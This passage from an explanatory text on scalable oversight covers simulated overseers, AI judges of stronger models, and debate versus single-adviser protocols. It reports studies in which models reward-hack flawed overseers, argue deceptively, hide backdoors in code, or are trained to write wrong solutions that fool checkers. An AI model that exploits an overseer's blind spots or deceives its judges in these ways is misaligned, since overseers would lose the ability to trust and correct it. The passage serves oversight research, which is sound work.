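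Evaluators can catch some consistent mistakes by including pairs whose correct verdicts must differ, such as a function before and after a programmer fixes a proven security hole. A critic that approves both versions is wrong about the first. This test requires a known flaw, so it cannot show that a critic misses a kind of flaw nobody has discovered.

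## Testing with simulated overseers

An evaluator can avoid much of the uncertainty about human error by replacing the human overseer with a deliberately flawed program or an AI model weaker than the one it oversees. If the task has an answer key, the evaluator can identify every mistake the simulated overseer makes.

Simulation is also far cheaper than hiring human judges. Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of paid work to collect 6,476 human judgements for their debate experiments. A later study that used only AI judges made about five million calls to language models.

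### Flaws written into a program

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment based on the party game CodeNames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A simple program then guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The clue's true score is the number of good words guessed. If the clue is "ocean" and the most similar words are, in order, "wave", "ship" and the bad word "bank", the score is 2.

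The overseer is a short program that estimates this score, and the model trains on its estimates. The researchers wrote one overseer without flaws and three with them:

- The lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so it sometimes underestimates the score.
- The negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words. If it skipped "bank", it would carry on counting good words and overestimate the score.
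- The biased overseer looks at every word but halves the similarity of two bad words to the clue, so it also overestimates.

They then tried two forms of assistance. In the first, the model lists the words its clue targets, and the overseer only has to decide whether the program will guess them all. In the second, a critic also names bad words that it expects the program to guess before one of the listed words, and the overseer only has to check those claims.

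The researchers made the test harder by also rewarding the model for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would. The table shows the average true score on 4,096 games after this training.

| Overseer | No assistance | Model lists its words | Critic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Lazy | 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
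| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Listing the words fully compensated for laziness, and the critic compensated for negligence too. The researchers acknowledge that their code guarantees this, because an overseer that no longer has to search the bad words cannot skip any. Neither method fully compensated for bias, since the overseer still makes the final comparison. Ana's belief that the "starts with" check is safe is a flaw of this kind, because even if a critic directs her to the right line of code, she will still decide that nothing is wrong with it.

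The extra reward exposed weaknesses that ordinary training partly hid. With the unassisted negligent overseer, it lowered the model's true score from 2.78 to 1.73, which the overseer estimated as 4.00.

A reader commented that critics have an unrealistic advantage in this game. The most damaging criticism is always the bad word closest to the clue, and that word also determines the true score. In a real debate, a critic may raise a convincing objection that nobody can easily refute, even though the answer is correct. The simulated overseers also never accept a claim just because the assistant made it, so the experiment cannot measure over-reliance.

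### Whether honesty pays

Experiments with simulated overseers usually report how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this rewards the wrong thing. They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI agent does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{honest}} - \log p_{\text{deceptive}}$$

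*p*(honest) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(deceptive) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that instead. These come from separate trials, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29.

Suppose an evaluator compares two methods, using an agent that argues for the truth 90% of the time. In the first, the judge believes whatever the agent says. In the second, the judge questions the agent, then gives its answer a probability of 0.8 if the agent is honest and 0.3 if it is deceptive.

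| | Judge always believes | Judge asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the right answer, agent honest 90% of the time | 90% | 79% |
| The same, agent honest 50% of the time | 50% | 75% |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.98 |

A judge that blindly trusts the agent scores well on accuracy as long as the agent is mostly honest. But blind trust gives the agent no reason to stay honest, because it scores as well by lying as by telling the truth. The agent score difference measures the agent's incentive to be honest without assuming how often it lies.

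The measure can also favour excessive suspicion. A judge who assigns a probability of 0.4 to honest answers and 0.2 to deceptive ones scores 0.69, despite usually rejecting the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a variant in their own experiment that is equal to twice the plain difference between the two probabilities. It gives this judge the same score, 0.4, as a judge who assigns 0.8 and 0.6. An evaluator should still report accuracy alongside either version.

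In a small demonstration with 100 school-level mathematics questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate had the highest agent score difference. Letting the judge question a single adviser did worse than giving the judge no adviser. As in other debate experiments, the results depend on how well a model lies when told to.

### Weaker models as judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early study of AI judges, with five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated on nine tasks, and four models of varying strength judged the debates. Judges generally did better with debate than with a single adviser, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

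Debate had mixed results compared with having judges answer the question alone. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When judges had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 gained a little from text-only debates and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B did better alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

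The 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues helps explain this pattern. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and its baseline was fairer because the solver defended only its own solution. The table shows how much adding a critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right solutions and wrong ones.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
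|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

The second and third changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three pairings, most of the improvement came from the judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points.

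The two pairings without a gain met neither of the conditions described earlier, that the critic be more accurate than the judge and that the judge check the critic's claims. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. The judges that gained worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time with a critic.

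Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions before relying on a critic. But in the three successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so accepting the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well. A judge who checks the critic's claims is most valuable when the critic might be dishonest, and the experiment did not include a dishonest critic.

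Simulated judges also make it practical to train a model through debate, which takes far more judgements than people could supply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opponent, but the judge stayed reliable throughout training when a critic argued against the model.

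*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when the overseen system is rated 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style scale, oversight succeeds 52% of the time in debates but only 10% of the time against backdoors hidden in code. The estimated success rates fall further as the overseen system grows stronger.

### How well AI judges predict people

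None of these results directly measures how well people would have done. In three studies, people and AI judges received the same kinds of help.

| Study | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52% | 71% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |
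| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84–85% | 77% | 79% |

(A range means that the group with one adviser and the group with a debate started from different scores.)

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the three conditions ranked in the same order by accuracy for people and AI judges, but a single adviser improved people's accuracy by 18 points and the AI judges' by only 6. An evaluator who had tested only AI judges would have greatly underestimated how much the adviser helped people.

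Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. These people judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, as did all four kinds of AI judge in the study. After debates, people and AI judges without special instructions were both right about 70% of the time, but they agreed on only 68% of individual verdicts. These figures imply that both were wrong on about 14% of the claims, so the AI judges shared only about half of people's mistakes. The AI judges' results could be used to predict which method would work better for people, but were a poor guide to which claims would mislead them.

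Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. After debates, these judges were correct up to 78.5% of the time, but agreed with people slightly less often (66%). Improving an AI judge's accuracy can thus make it a worse stand-in for a person.

The most recent comparison is less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the adviser did not help. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to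 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after debates, though that drop could be due to chance. Whether debate seemed to help or harm could therefore have depended on which AI judge the evaluator chose.

The human result is uncertain. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be luck. It finished 9 points above the adviser group, but the two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

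The AI judges also started from a different position, because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold false beliefs about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view but change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so it may have been playing a part rather than weighing the evidence.

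In one case, simulated overseers did predict how a model's training would affect human judgement. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write both solutions that small AI checkers could verify and wrong solutions that would fool them. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones.

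### Patience, bias and shared mistakes

Simulated people tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the user of an AI agent. The models volunteered more information, complained less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test and found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Both studies looked at customers rather than overseers, but a simulated overseer who never loses patience would be just as unrealistic.

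In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong AI models gave debating speeches lower scores than people did, so an evaluator cannot correct simulated ratings by making them all a little harsher. Other biases vary too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that only some of the biases found in AI judges resemble human ones.

AI judges also repeat one another's mistakes more than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for panels of judges, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. This may be why combining votes improved accuracy for the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study but not for the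 AI judges. Tests with simulated panels are therefore likely to underestimate what human panels can do.

The simulated overseer may also make some of the same mistakes as the assistant. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same developer or with the same basic design are especially likely to make the same errors. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and critic came from the same developer. Such a judge may miss the same flaws as the critic, some of which a person might have noticed. But it may also find the critic's explanations easier to follow than a person would. Using a judge from another developer reduces the problem but does not remove it.

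Before relying on a simulated result, an evaluator should show people a random sample of the same transcripts and compare their verdicts with the simulated ones, item by item. The sample should include methods that did badly in simulation. An evaluator who screened methods only with Claude Sonnet 4 would have discarded debate before any of Carro's human participants tried it.
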